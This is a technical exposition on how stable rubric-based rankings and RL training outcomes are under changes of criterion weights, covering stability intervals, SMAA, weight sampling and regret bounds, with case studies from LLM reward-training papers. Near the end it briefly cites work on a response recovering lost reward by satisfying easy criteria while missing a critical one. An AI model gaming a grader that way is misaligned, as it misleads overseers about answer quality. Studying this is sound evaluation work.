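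Each piece is *convex*, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If two weight vectors both put y ahead of z, any mixture of them does too, because y's lead under the mixture is the same mixture of its two leads. Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2018), in *On Obtaining Stable Rankings*, prove that every ranking occupies exactly one such piece. They find it using only the ties between neighbours in the ranking, since a list in which each candidate beats the next is already in order.

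When the plausible set has flat sides, as it does when the designer gives an interval for each weight, the designer only has to check its corners. By convexity, a ranking that is the same at every corner is the same everywhere inside. This check also works for the winner, but not for every question about rank, because the weights that keep a particular item in the top few can form a non-convex region (Chen and Jagadish, 2026, *The General Stability of Ranking*). Candidate C, for example, comes second at both ends of the plausible set but third between 0.44 and 0.56.

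### The winner and the full ranking

At the nominal accuracy weight of 0.6, the ranking is A, C, B, D. A wins at every weight above 0.5, which is 75% of the plausible set, but the full ranking holds only between 0.56 and 0.636, or about 19% of the set. To win, A must beat each of the other three, and the closest of those comparisons ties at 0.5. The full ranking also requires C to beat B and B to beat D. C and B tie at 0.56, and B and D tie at 0.636, so most of the additional instability is in B's position relative to C and D.

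A program that returns a single answer needs only the winner to be stable, so 75% is the relevant figure. An evolutionary search that keeps the best two candidates needs A and C to stay on top, which happens on 60% of the plausible set. The pairwise rewards in *Focal Reward* depend on the full ranking and the margins between answers. Testing the full ranking when only the winner matters will make a fairly safe choice look fragile.

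### Changing one weight at a time

A simple test is to change one weight, rescale the others so that the total is still 1, and recompute the ranking. If the weight of criterion k rises from wₖ to wₖ + δ, each of the other weights is multiplied by (1 − wₖ − δ) / (1 − wₖ), which preserves the ratios between them. *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Some Deterministic Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods* (Triantaphyllou and Sánchez, 1997) formalised sensitivity analysis of this general kind for the weighted sum and two other methods, covering changes in the candidates' scores as well as in the weights.

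A weight's *stability interval* is the range over which it can move without changing the ranking. In the running example, the interval for accuracy is 0.56 to 0.636 if the full ranking must hold, and 0.5 to 1 if only A's win matters. O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues (2026), in *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum*, note that analysts have found such intervals by altering weights by hand, comparing scenarios or searching step by step. Their method calculates the exact interval for a weighted sum without enumeration or simulation. This works because each candidate's lead over another changes at a constant rate as the weight moves, so one linear equation gives the point where they tie.

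One-at-a-time tests can miss a reversal caused by several weights changing together. Suppose a rubric adds concision as a third criterion, with weights of 0.4 for accuracy, 0.3 for clarity and 0.3 for concision. Essay P scores 79, 80 and 50 on the three criteria, and essay Q scores 70, 60 and 70. The designer thinks each weight could be off by up to 0.1.

| Accuracy weight | Clarity weight | Concision weight | P's total | Q's total |
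|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 70.6 | 67.0 |
| 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 67.7 | 67.4 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 67.6 | 68.0 |

The second row raises the weight on concision by 0.1 and rescales the other two weights. Of the six ways to change a single weight by 0.1, this one reduces P's lead the most, but P still wins. In the third row, the extra weight for concision comes entirely from clarity, the criterion on which P most outscores Q. Q then wins, even though no weight differs from its nominal value by more than 0.1.

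The stability intervals are misleading when read together. P stays ahead if clarity is above 0.15, if concision is below 0.41, and if accuracy has any weight, but each limit holds only if the other two weights keep their original ratio. The weights in the third row lie inside all three intervals, yet P is no longer ahead. This problem can't arise with two criteria, because one weight determines the other. With ten criteria, the possible weights form a nine-dimensional space, and one-at-a-time tests examine only ten lines through it.

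O'Shea and colleagues also use the intervals to identify the most sensitive weights, considering both how far each can rise and how far it can fall. In the example, concision has the least room to rise and clarity has the least room to fall, so neither is clearly more sensitive than the other. A designer with time to reconsider only some of the weights should start with those two.

### The smallest change that produces a different winner

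Mareschal and Wolters (1995) developed a way to find the smallest change of weights that would put a given candidate first. In the running example, B comes first once the accuracy weight falls from 0.6 to just under 0.5. No weights can put C first, because its total is always 62 and the better of A and B always scores at least 65. D can't come first either, because C always scores higher.

This approach lets all the weights change at once, so it can find the reversal that one-at-a-time tests missed. Moving 0.09 of weight from clarity to concision makes P and Q tie, whereas raising concision and rescaling the other weights requires an increase of almost 0.11. If the designer measures a change by the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, linear programming (a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints) can find the smallest change that produces a tie or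 show that none exists.

The result is easy to use in an argument. Anyone who prefers B to A must claim that accuracy deserves less than half the weight, and the designer can judge that claim directly. Knowing that A wins on 75% of the plausible set is harder to act on.

The share of the plausible set that a candidate wins and the distance to the nearest tie can also disagree. If the nominal accuracy weight were 0.51 instead of 0.6, A would still win on 75% of the plausible set, but a change of little more than 0.01 would put B first. Paradowski (2026), in *From Exhaustive Robustness to Local Sensitivity*, raises this concern about methods that summarise the whole weight space, and adds a local test that increases one weight by 0.02, moves to the nearest weight vector on the simplex, and measures how the candidates' values change. The paper demonstrates the test with TOPSIS, a method that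 scores candidates by their closeness to an ideal, but the concern applies equally to weighted sums. A designer should report both measures.

### Stability as a share of the weights

Asudeh and colleagues define the stability of a ranking as the share of acceptable weights that produce it. Their main example is CSMetrics, which ranks computer science institutions by combining measured citations with predicted future ones. The only weight to choose is α, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of measured citations. As α runs from 0 to 1, the top 100 departments appear in 336 different orders, so the average stability of an order is 0.3%.

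At α = 0.3, Cornell comes eleventh, just outside the top ten, and only 0.3% of the possible weights produce the same overall ranking. The most stable ranking, at α = 0.608, puts Cornell tenth. Cornell could reasonably question the choice of 0.3, although even the most stable ranking holds under only 2% of the possible weights.

Researchers disagree about whether a designer should adopt the most stable ranking. Asudeh and colleagues offer algorithms that find it within an acceptable range of weights, and argue that stable rankings are likely to be more meaningful. Chen and Jagadish regard stability only as a measure of robustness and warn that the most stable ranking isn't necessarily the most appropriate. Their view is more convincing for rubrics. Moving α from 0.3 to 0.608 doubles the importance of measured citations, and only the value of citations could justify that change, not the spacing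 of the departments' scores. In the running example, the most stable ranking is A, C, D, B, which covers 41% of the plausible set. Adopting it would mean choosing an accuracy weight above 0.636 because of where B and D happen to tie. Removing D would merge that range of weights with the one beside it, even though the value of accuracy wouldn't have changed.

### Giving credit for similar rankings

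The share of weight vectors that reproduce a full ranking falls towards zero as the list grows, even if the important parts of the ranking hardly change. Chen and Jagadish ranked 30 universities on eight attributes with equal weights, then drew two million other weight vectors. Only ten of them reproduced the ranking exactly. But the same five universities filled the top five places in 69% of the draws, and at least four of them were in the top five in 98%.

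Their alternative, *general stability*, gives partial credit to rankings that resemble the original. The user chooses a distance d between rankings, and a ranking at distance d earns a credit of e⁻ᵈ, so an identical ranking earns 1 and a very different one earns almost nothing. General stability is the average credit over all the acceptable weights:

general stability = sum over all rankings of (share of weights × e⁻ᵈ)

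In one example, four rankings result from 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the weights. The first ranking is at distance 1 from the two middle ones and 5 from the last, so its general stability is 0.2 + 0.6e⁻¹ + 0.2e⁻⁵ = 0.42. The last ranking is at distance 4 from the middle ones, so its general stability is 0.21. Both have an exact stability of 0.2, but the first has a higher general stability because the middle rankings, which cover 60% of the weights, are closer to it.

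The distance determines which changes count. If a change of winner has infinite distance and every other change has zero distance, general stability equals the winner's share, which is 75% in the running example. Chen and Jagadish also propose a distance of 1/k, where k is the first position at which two rankings differ. Weights that reproduce the nominal ranking A, C, B, D then get full credit. Weights that produce A, C, D, B get 0.72, those that produce A, B, C, D get 0.61, and those that make B the winner get 0.37. The average credit is 0.67, compared with an exact stability of 0.19.

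A figure of 0.67 is weak evidence of stability because no ranking can score below 0.37 on this distance, even if the winner changes under every other weighting. The same caution applies to the 30 universities, whose general stability was 0.993 under another distance that emphasises the top places. That distance never gives less than 0.32, and swapping the top two universities reduces the credit only from 1 to 0.78. It is suitable for checking whether the leading group is broadly right, but the winner's share is the better measure for someone who will pick one winner.

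Across 420 target rankings from seven datasets, exact stability had a rank correlation of only 0.25 to 0.28 with general stability under three distances, so the choice of distance strongly affects which rankings look robust. A simple count is sometimes clearer than either measure. When Chen and Jagadish slightly varied equal weights for 500 universities, the top 100 had exactly the same members in only 7% of draws, but on average 98.4 of the original 100 remained. Losing one or two candidates would probably be acceptable in a search that keeps the best 100 of 500.

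### Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis

*Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (SMAA) draws many weight vectors from a probability distribution, ranks the candidates under each, and counts how often each candidate takes each place. Its main output is the *rank acceptability index*, the probability that a candidate takes a given place. If every accuracy weight from 0.4 to 0.8 is equally likely, the running example gives these indices.

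| Candidate | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0% | 1.35 |
| B | 25% | 15% | 19% | 41% | 2.76 |
| C | 0% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 2.30 |
| D | 0% | 0% | 41% | 59% | 3.59 |

The table shows that B is risky, since it often comes first but comes last even more often. C never comes first or last. A single stability figure for the winner would not show either fact.

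The *pairwise winning index* is the probability that one candidate beats another. In the running example, A beats B with probability 75%, C with 90% and D with 100%. C beats B with probability 60%, and B beats D with 59%. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, combined SMAA with the Condorcet method, which builds a ranking from head-to-head comparisons. They applied it to the Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries on seven dimensions, because countries that do badly could dispute any fixed weights. The head-to-head results above give the order A, C, B, D, as do the average ranks. This is also the nominal ranking, which holds on only 19% of the plausible set. A ranking can therefore have low exact stability and still be a good summary of what the plausible weights imply.

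SMAA also reports each candidate's *central weights*, the average of all the weight vectors that put it first. The central accuracy weight is 0.65 for A and 0.45 for B. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026) explain in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* that central weights let decision-makers reason from a candidate to the priorities that would justify it. A panel that can't agree on numbers may still be able to say whether 0.65 or 0.45 is closer to its view. C and D have no central weights because they never come first.

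Another measure, the *confidence factor*, is the probability that a candidate ranks first under its central weights. With fixed scores and a weighted sum, it is always 1 for a candidate that can win, because the weights that make the candidate win form a convex region, and the average of a convex region lies inside it. The confidence factor is informative only if the scores are also uncertain, for instance because the judge gives a different score each time.

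### Drawing the weights

Calculating exact shares is easy with two criteria but becomes impractical with many, so most of these measures rely on sampling. The procedure is the same for any result that the designer wants to test:

1. Draw a weight vector from the plausible set.
2. Calculate every candidate's total and record whether the result holds.
3. Repeat N times, and report the fraction of draws in which it held.

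A program can draw weights uniformly from the whole simplex by generating an exponential random number for each criterion and dividing each number by their sum. The resulting weights follow the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1. (Using uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 instead produces too many vectors of nearly equal weights.) If the plausible set is smaller than the simplex, the program can discard draws that fall outside the set. If it would have to discard too many, it can use hit-and-run sampling, which takes random steps that never leave the set. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) mentions this alternative.

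A centred Dirichlet distribution gives more probability to weights near the nominal ones. Its parameters are the nominal weights multiplied by a concentration c, so each weight has its nominal value wᵢ as its mean and a standard deviation of √(wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)/(c + 1)). For a nominal weight of 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.15 if c is 10 and 0.07 if c is 50.

If the true share is p, the standard error of the estimate from N draws is √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.75, that is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 draws and 0.4 with 10,000. The error does not depend on the number of criteria or candidates, so 10,000 draws are enough for most purposes, and a laptop can rank hundreds of candidates that many times in seconds. Rare results are harder to measure. When Chen and Jagadish found ten matches in two million draws, the standard error was about a third of the estimate, and reducing it to 2% of the estimate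 would take about half a billion draws. If a result never appears in 10,000 draws, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that its share is below 0.03%, but not that it is zero.

More draws reduce the sampling error in the share, but not the share's dependence on how the designer distributes probability over the plausible set. The table shows the running example under five distributions, all confined to accuracy weights from 0.4 to 0.8.

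| Distribution | A wins | Nominal ranking holds |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over weights | 75% | 19% |
| Uniform over directions | 73% | 20% |
| Centred Dirichlet, c = 10 | 81% | 23% |
| Centred Dirichlet, c = 50 | 93% | 42% |
| Half at 0.4 and half at 0.8 | 50% | 0% |

The second row follows Asudeh and colleagues and Chen and Jagadish, who sample evenly over the directions of the weight vectors from the origin. This choice hardly matters with two criteria, but with ten it makes weights near the centre of the simplex 100,000 times as likely as weights near a corner, according to the density formula in Chen and Jagadish. Two analysts who both report "uniform" sampling could therefore obtain quite different shares.

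Even draws that are uniform over the simplex favour weightings in which no criterion dominates. With ten criteria, only about 2% of draws give any criterion more than half of the weight. A designer who suspects that factual correctness should have 60% of the weight would learn very little from such a test and should restrict the plausible set first.

The choice should depend on why the weights are uncertain. If a designer has a definite view but can't express it precisely, a centred distribution is sensible, and repeating the elicitation several times gives some idea of c. If a panel is split between accuracy weights of 0.4 and 0.8, a centred distribution is badly wrong, and the last row is the right one to use. It shows that the panel disagrees about the winner.

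SMAA studies usually assume a uniform distribution when they have no information about preferences, and often a truncated normal one when they do. Arcidiacono and colleagues instead infer the distribution from the decision-maker's choices between pairs of candidates. They find a reference weighting that fits those choices and assign less probability to weightings further from it. This replaces an arbitrary distribution with one based on some evidence, but it still assumes that probability declines with distance from a single centre. When the designer can't defend any distribution, reporting the range of results across several is more honest than reporting one percentage.

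### Reweighting a comparison of student and model essays

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, ran this kind of test on a small study of Korean argumentative writing. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored six student essays and 24 essays by four language models. Their rubric had 16 criteria and gave 40 of its 100 points to content, 10 to organisation and 50 to expression. Park and Han then recalculated the averages twice, first with equal weights for the 16 criteria and then with equal weights for the three groups of criteria.

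| Writer | Original weights | Equal criteria | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 53.4 | 55.5 | 53.5 |
| Solar | 67.7 | 72.4 | 72.3 |
| Llama3.1 | 69.4 | 73.4 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2 | 75.9 | 80.7 | 81.9 |

Llama3.1 ranks above Solar under the original weights but below it when the groups are weighted equally. The two models have the same average for content, while Solar is better at organisation and Llama3.1 at expression. Their order therefore depends only on the weight of organisation relative to expression. They tie when organisation has about five sixths of the weight of expression, compared with one fifth in the original rubric. Anyone claiming that one model writes better would have to justify their choice of ratio.

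The gap between the students and the models survived both changes, and the smallest gap grew from 14 points to 17 with equal criteria and 19 with equal groups. In fact, no reweighting of the three groups could have closed it, because every model had a higher average than the students on all three. ("Keeping the Pareto front instead of fixing weights" returns to comparisons that no weights in a plausible set can reverse.)

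Changing the weights of individual criteria could close the gap between the students and the models. The students had the highest average for creative content, which carried 10 of the 100 points. Based on the published averages, the students would match the models' combined average if creative content had 44% of the weight and the other criteria kept their relative weights. If the extra weight came from the criteria on which the models led by most, such as register and spelling, 32% would be enough. Both figures are well above 10%, so the gap would survive moderate disagreement about how much creativity should count, but not the view that originality is the main purpose of an essay.

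The readers also agreed much less about creative content than about the total. The reliability of their combined scores was 0.41 for creative content and 0.82 for the total, where 1 means perfect agreement. A designer who gave creative content a third of the weight would rely heavily on these less reliable scores. The sample also included only six student essays, and the readers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models. Reweighting the scores can't correct for either of these problems.

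## Testing whether a search result survives a change of weights

A designer who doubts a weight after a search has finished can re-score the stored candidates by applying the new weights to their score vectors, or re-run the whole search under the new weights, which may take as much computation as the original search. The two methods can give considerably different answers, because the stored candidates are those the old weights favoured.

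### What re-scoring misses

Suppose a search in the running example uses the nominal accuracy weight of 0.6 and stores only its best two candidates. It keeps A, with 70 points, and C, with 62, and discards B, with 60. If the right accuracy weight turns out to be 0.4, re-scoring gives A 60 points and C 62, so choosing A seems to lose 2 points. A new search at 0.4 would find B, which scores 70, so choosing A actually loses 10. Re-scoring also exaggerates A's stability. Without B, A wins at every accuracy weight above 0.44, which is 90% of the plausible set. When B is included, A wins in only 75% of the set.

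If the search always finds the best reachable candidate and the judge's scores don't vary, re-scoring stored candidates can understate sensitivity but not overstate it. If a stored candidate overtakes the winner under new weights, the winner is no longer the best. If none does, there may still be a better candidate that the search discarded or never produced. Regret calculated from the stored pool is therefore a lower bound on the true regret. Saving the score vectors of discarded candidates would help, and would have revealed B here, but it wouldn't supply the descendants of B that a long search at 0.4 might have developed.

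The same problem affects training. A policy trained to favour accuracy will rarely produce the clearest answers it could have learned to write, so drawing more answers from it and re-scoring them mostly means comparing variations on one style.

### The best reachable total

The best weighted sum that a search could reach under weights w is

V(w) = max over y of w·s(y)

Here w·s(y) is the weighted sum, and the maximum covers every candidate the search could produce. For a training run, y is a policy and s(y) is its average score vector.

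V is a *convex* function, which means that its value at a mixture of two weight vectors never exceeds the same mixture of its values at the two vectors. This holds because the total of the best candidate at the mixture is the same mixture of that candidate's totals at the two vectors, and neither total can exceed V at the same vector.

Because V is convex, a designer can use its values at two weights to put an upper bound on it at any weight between them, even one nobody has tried. In the running example, searches at the two ends of the plausible set give V = 70 at an accuracy weight of 0.4 and V = 80 at 0.8. V is therefore at most 75 at the nominal weight of 0.6, which is halfway between them. A scores 70 at that weight, so no reachable candidate, including any that the nominal search missed, can beat A by more than 5 points there.

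Where one candidate is the unique winner, the slope of V is that candidate's score vector, because a small enough change in the weights leaves it in first place. V then changes by exactly the sum of each weight's change multiplied by the winner's score on that criterion. This is a special case of the envelope theorem. With two criteria, raising the accuracy weight lowers the clarity weight by the same amount, so the slope is the winner's accuracy score minus its clarity score.

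In the running example, the best total V(w) is 90 − 50w below w = 0.5, where B wins, and 40 + 50w above it, where A wins. Both formulas give 65 at w = 0.5, so V is continuous there, but its slope changes from −50 to 50 and the winner's score vector jumps from (40, 90) to (90, 40). Searches at w = 0.49 and w = 0.51 both give a best total of 65.5. A designer who compared only these totals would conclude that the change of weights had no effect, although the new winner scores 50 points higher on accuracy and 50 points lower on clarity than the old one.

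### The loss from searching with the wrong weights

Suppose that the right weights are w, but the designer searches with w′. Let y be the best candidate under w and y′ the one that the search returns. The loss, measured with the right weights, is

w·(s(y) − s(y′))

Because y′ is the best candidate under w′, y cannot have a higher total there, so w′·(s(y) − s(y′)) is zero or negative. Subtracting it from the loss can only increase the result, which gives

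loss ≤ (w − w′)·(s(y) − s(y′))

For a search at 0.4 when 0.6 is right, y is A and y′ is B. The weight vectors (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) differ by (0.2, −0.2), and the score vectors differ by (50, −50), so the bound is 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 20. The actual loss is 70 − 60 = 10. The other 10 points are the loss from the opposite mistake, choosing A when 0.4 is right. The bound always equals the sum of these two losses.

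The loss is small if the two weight vectors are close or the two winners are similar. With scores from 0 to 100, moving 0.05 of the weight from one criterion to another loses at most 10 points, even if the winner changes completely. When the best reachable candidates form a smooth curve, small errors in the weights matter even less, because the winner also moves gradually. Suppose accuracy and clarity can take any values whose squares add up to 100². If the right accuracy weight is 0.6, searching with 0.5 loses 1.4 points and searching with 0.4 loses 5.5, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

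These results assume an exact search. If the search at w′ can miss the best total by up to ε points, the bound increases by ε. A designer can check afterwards whether each search's winner scores at least as well under that search's weights as every other search's winner, as it must if the searches are exact. If it doesn't, at least part of the difference comes from the search itself.

### How agreeing criteria become rivals

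Among ordinary candidates, accuracy and clarity may rise together because some writers are better at both. A search removes much of that variation by discarding weak candidates. The remaining ones differ mainly in how they divide limited space or effort between the criteria, so a gain on one tends to come with a loss on another.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each draft has an overall quality r, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an angle θ that sets the balance between the two criteria, spread evenly between 30 and 60 degrees. Accuracy is 100r cos θ and clarity is 100r sin θ. The two scores correlate at 0.83 over all the drafts, but at −0.91 among drafts with r above 0.9.

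With two criteria, if two candidates on the Pareto front have different scores, each must be better on one criterion. Otherwise, one would dominate the other and remove it from the front. With more criteria, two can improve together along the front while a third gets worse. If one reachable candidate is the best on every criterion, the criteria don't conflict, and that candidate wins whatever the weights are.

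In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. They scored the diagrams for syntactic quality (following the rules of the notation), pragmatic quality (being easy to understand) and semantic quality (matching a reference diagram). Training Qwen 2.5 14B with equal weights raised syntactic quality from 0.869 to 0.888 and pragmatic quality from 0.807 to 0.923. A separate run with three times as much weight on pragmatic quality as on each of the others reached 0.946 for pragmatic quality but only 0.812 for syntactic quality. Both criteria improved under equal weights, but the extra weight on pragmatic quality apparently reduced syntactic quality.

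In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for solving mathematics problems correctly and for using no more than 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). DeepSeek-R1-7B's results depended on how hard the problems were. On the Minerva benchmark, the share of answers over the limit fell from 41.8% to 0.2% while accuracy rose from 49.8% to 53.2%. On AIME, a harder competition, the share over the limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 55.4% to 50.2%. This fits the idea that criteria conflict once there is no room left to improve both. However, a smaller model's correctness dropped early in training, while it was learning to write shorter answers, so criteria can also conflict before the end of a search.

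Some criteria continue to agree. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes training a model with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, and reports that accuracy and clarity pushed the model in the same direction while conciseness had a largely separate effect. None of these results tracks how the correlation between two criteria changes from ordinary candidates to optimised ones, so they do not establish how often criteria that agree at first come to conflict. A designer can check for this directly by calculating the correlation between the criteria among the best candidates at several stages of a search.

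### Three tests that found small differences

Three training studies changed a rubric's weights, or removed them, and found little difference in the final scores.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, with rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers, and tested it on another 1,000. The policy scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% without the importance labels. Dropping the pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%, while keeping only the essential criteria reduced it to 34.9%. They concluded that weights and pitfalls made little difference, and suggested that the pitfalls might have been too generic to penalise bad answers effectively.

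Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, trained agents to use software tools safely. Their rubrics cover tool choice, the arguments (inputs) passed to the tools, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. They compared fixed weights with weights that a language model wrote for each task. For harmful tasks, the fixed weights are 3.0 for tool choice, 0.5 for arguments, 2.5 for the response and 0 for helpfulness. For benign tasks, they are 3.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for everything else. Loye and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and GLM-4.7-Flash, and measured safety on four benchmarks and usefulness on a test of tool calling. Compared with the generated weights, fixed weights raised the safety score by 0.1 to 3.0 points and changed the usefulness score by between −1.0 and +0.8 points.

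Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base to write its own rubric before answering. Part of the reward measures how well the answer satisfies a reference rubric from the dataset, and another part how well it satisfies the model's own rubric. They varied the ratio between these parts, and also trained with each part alone. The table shows the average score on three instruction-following tests. The last column measures the quality of the trained model's rubrics by how accurately another model judged answers when using them.

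| Reference rubric : own rubric | Instruction-following average | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 56.8 | 74.6 |
| 5:3 | 57.1 | not reported |
| 1:1 | 57.1 | not reported |
| 3:5 | 57.9 | 73.6 |
| Own only | 57.2 | 68.1 |

They also changed the relative weight of strict requirements, such as a word limit, and general principles, such as completeness. Changing the ratio from 2:1 to 1:1 reduced the average score on two instruction-following tests from 45.2 to 44.6.

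### A case with a large difference

Rombach and colleagues found a much larger effect. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with equal weights and then with one criterion weighted three times as heavily as each of the others, starting both runs from a version already trained on example diagrams. Emphasising syntax reduced syntactic quality from 0.926 to 0.662. The same change reduced Qwen's syntactic quality only from 0.888 to 0.881.

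An exact search could not have produced the Llama result, because the policy trained with extra weight on syntax would score at least as well under those weights as the equal-weight policy. The next table checks this by applying each targeted weighting to the published average scores. The "targeted" policy is the one trained with the weights in that row.

| Weights on syntax, pragmatics, semantics | Llama, equal | Llama, targeted | Qwen, equal | Qwen, targeted |
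|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1:1 | 0.861 | 0.684 | 0.831 | 0.832 |
| 1:3:1 | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.848 |
| 1:1:3 | 0.728 | 0.663 | 0.702 | 0.684 |

All three targeted Llama policies do worse at their own objectives than the equal-weight policy does, so training failed to find policies that were clearly attainable. The averages include only valid diagrams, and these policies also produced fewer of those (38 to 82 out of 105, compared with 102 for the equal-weight policy).

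Rombach and colleagues conclude that equal weighting is the most robust default, but their repeated runs give reason to doubt that the weights caused the failures. They implemented the equal-weight reward in two separate programs that should give identical rewards. The Llama policies trained with them scored 0.926 and 0.869 for syntax. When training started from the original Llama model, without the example diagrams, the scores were 0.839 and 0.664.

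The policy at 0.664 also scored 0.885 for pragmatics and 0.546 for semantics, nearly the same as the policy that had collapsed under syntax-heavy weights (0.884 and 0.551). So equal weights can lead to the same poor result. The paper's significance tests compare pairs of trained models over the 105 descriptions. They show that the models differ, but not how much of the difference comes from the weights and how much from chance in a particular run.

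### Explaining the small differences

The differences in the three tests may be small because the policies really are robust, because the weights changed too little, or because the evaluation missed what changed. Random variation between runs makes each explanation harder to confirm. Gunjal and colleagues report 35.9% elsewhere in their paper for what appears to be the same setting as the 37.2% run. That 1.3-point gap is nearly as large as the 1.6-point effect of removing the labels. Loye and colleagues repeated a run with other random seeds only when the model's output had broken down. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of reward ratios, the largest change on any test is 1.7 points on IFBench, which is five prompts at 0.34 points each.

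The strongest case for real robustness is the comparison by Yu and colleagues. They varied the weights from all on one part of the reward to all on the other, and the average score varied by only 1.1 points. Their measurements suggest that the weights mattered little because the two parts mostly rewarded the same thing. After training on the reference rubric alone, answers on IFEval satisfied the model's own rubric 68.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% after training on its own rubric alone and 58.9% before training. But the result may not carry over to other models. With a smaller 4B model, the average over two tests ranged from 39.6 with the reference rubric alone to 43.2 with the model's own rubric alone.

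For Gunjal and colleagues, a narrow range of weights is a more likely explanation. On their rubric for the sodium bicarbonate question, replacing the training weights with equal ones moves only 12% of the total weight. If the criteria had equal variance and no correlation, the totals before and after would correlate at 0.96. Keeping only the essential criteria, which was the change that reduced the score, moves 62%. Their labels can also be used either as numbers in a formula or as words that the judge reads before giving an overall rating, so removing them doesn't necessarily replace one weight vector with another.

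Experiments by Liu and colleagues show that a test can miss an effect if it covers too narrow a range of weights. They kept the weight for correctness at 1 and reduced the weight for staying within the length limit from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of AIME answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues explain that a model tends to maximise the easier reward unless its weight is very small. In the running example, A likewise wins at every accuracy weight above 0.5, so a designer who tested 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 would see no change and might wrongly expect none at 0.45.

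The training algorithm can also cancel the effect of a change of weights. All three studies used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant, which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With two answers, the better one always gets 0.71 and the worse one −0.71, whether the gap is 1 point or 2, so a change of weights that preserves their order has no effect. In larger groups the relative spacing of the rewards also matters, but a change that multiplies every gap by the same factor still has no effect.

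The evaluation is a problem in at least two of the studies. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge answers both during training and in their HealthBench evaluation, so the final test would probably miss any fault that GPT-4o-mini fails to detect. When Yu and colleagues reduced the relative weight of strict requirements, they measured the result with two tests of strict requirements, which could show a loss on those requirements but not a gain in completeness. In their ratio experiment, training on the model's own rubric alone gave about the same average instruction-following score as training on the reference rubric alone, but the resulting rubrics were 6.4 points worse for judging other answers.

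An average can hide a difference even when it includes the right criteria. Suppose that one designer searches the running example with a weight of 0.4 and another with 0.6, and an independent test weights accuracy and clarity equally. The two winners, B and A, both score 65 on the test, so the result appears perfectly robust even though changing the weight replaced one winner with its opposite.

The RUBAS comparison is harder to interpret. Loye and colleagues used outside benchmarks, so shared blind spots are less of a concern. But they chose the fixed weights through the same ablation study, which favours those weights, and they summarise the result without measuring how far the generated weights differed from the fixed ones. Removing whole criteria from the Qwen3-8B rubric had much larger effects. Removing response safety lowered the safety score by 12.0 points, and removing tool-use safety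 lowered it by 5.7. Removing argument safety raised it by 6.2 points but lowered usefulness by 3.8, even though argument safety has only a twelfth of the weight on harmful tasks, which make up 85% of the training data. Either a small weight can have a large effect or separate runs vary by several points, and both possibilities undermine the claim that the choice of weights makes little difference.

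Together, the studies suggest that moderate changes around a sensible set of weights often have little effect on average benchmark scores, especially when the criteria reward similar behaviour. They don't show that these changes leave the policy's behaviour unchanged.

### A test protocol

A designer who can afford only a few re-runs should choose them to expose the largest possible loss.

1. **Re-score everything first.** Apply weights from across the plausible set to all stored score vectors, including those of discarded candidates. If this reverses the result, the designer already knows that the weights matter and can spend the re-runs on measuring how much.
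2. **Re-run at the corners of the plausible set.** The regret of the nominal winner under w is V(w) minus a straight-line function of w, so it is convex, and on a plausible set with flat sides its maximum lies at a corner. In the running example, A's regret is 10 at 0.4 and zero at 0.8. Ten criteria that can each move up or down by the same amount produce 252 corners, so the designer will usually need to group related criteria and test the corners where re-scoring finds the most regret. Criteria that conflict among the best candidates deserve priority over those that conflict in the starting pool.
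3. **Add one extreme run.** Removing an important criterion altogether checks whether the evaluation can detect any change. If the scores stay flat even then, flat scores at the corners are not evidence of robustness.
4. **Repeat the nominal run before interpreting differences.** If runs with identical weights have a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a true difference of 1 point with 80% probability takes about 17 runs per weighting, at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of 2 points takes about 6. Five or six runs at the nominal weights and at the most worrying corner are therefore a reasonable minimum, with single runs elsewhere to look for large effects. All the runs should use the same amount of computation and the same rule for choosing the final version.
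5. **Score every result under every weighting.** This gives the regret of each result directly. It also reveals failures of the search, as in the Llama runs, where policies did worse at their own objectives than a policy trained for something else.

The designer should then compare the score vectors, because different behaviour can produce similar totals. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. The comparison should therefore report the rate of critical failures separately.

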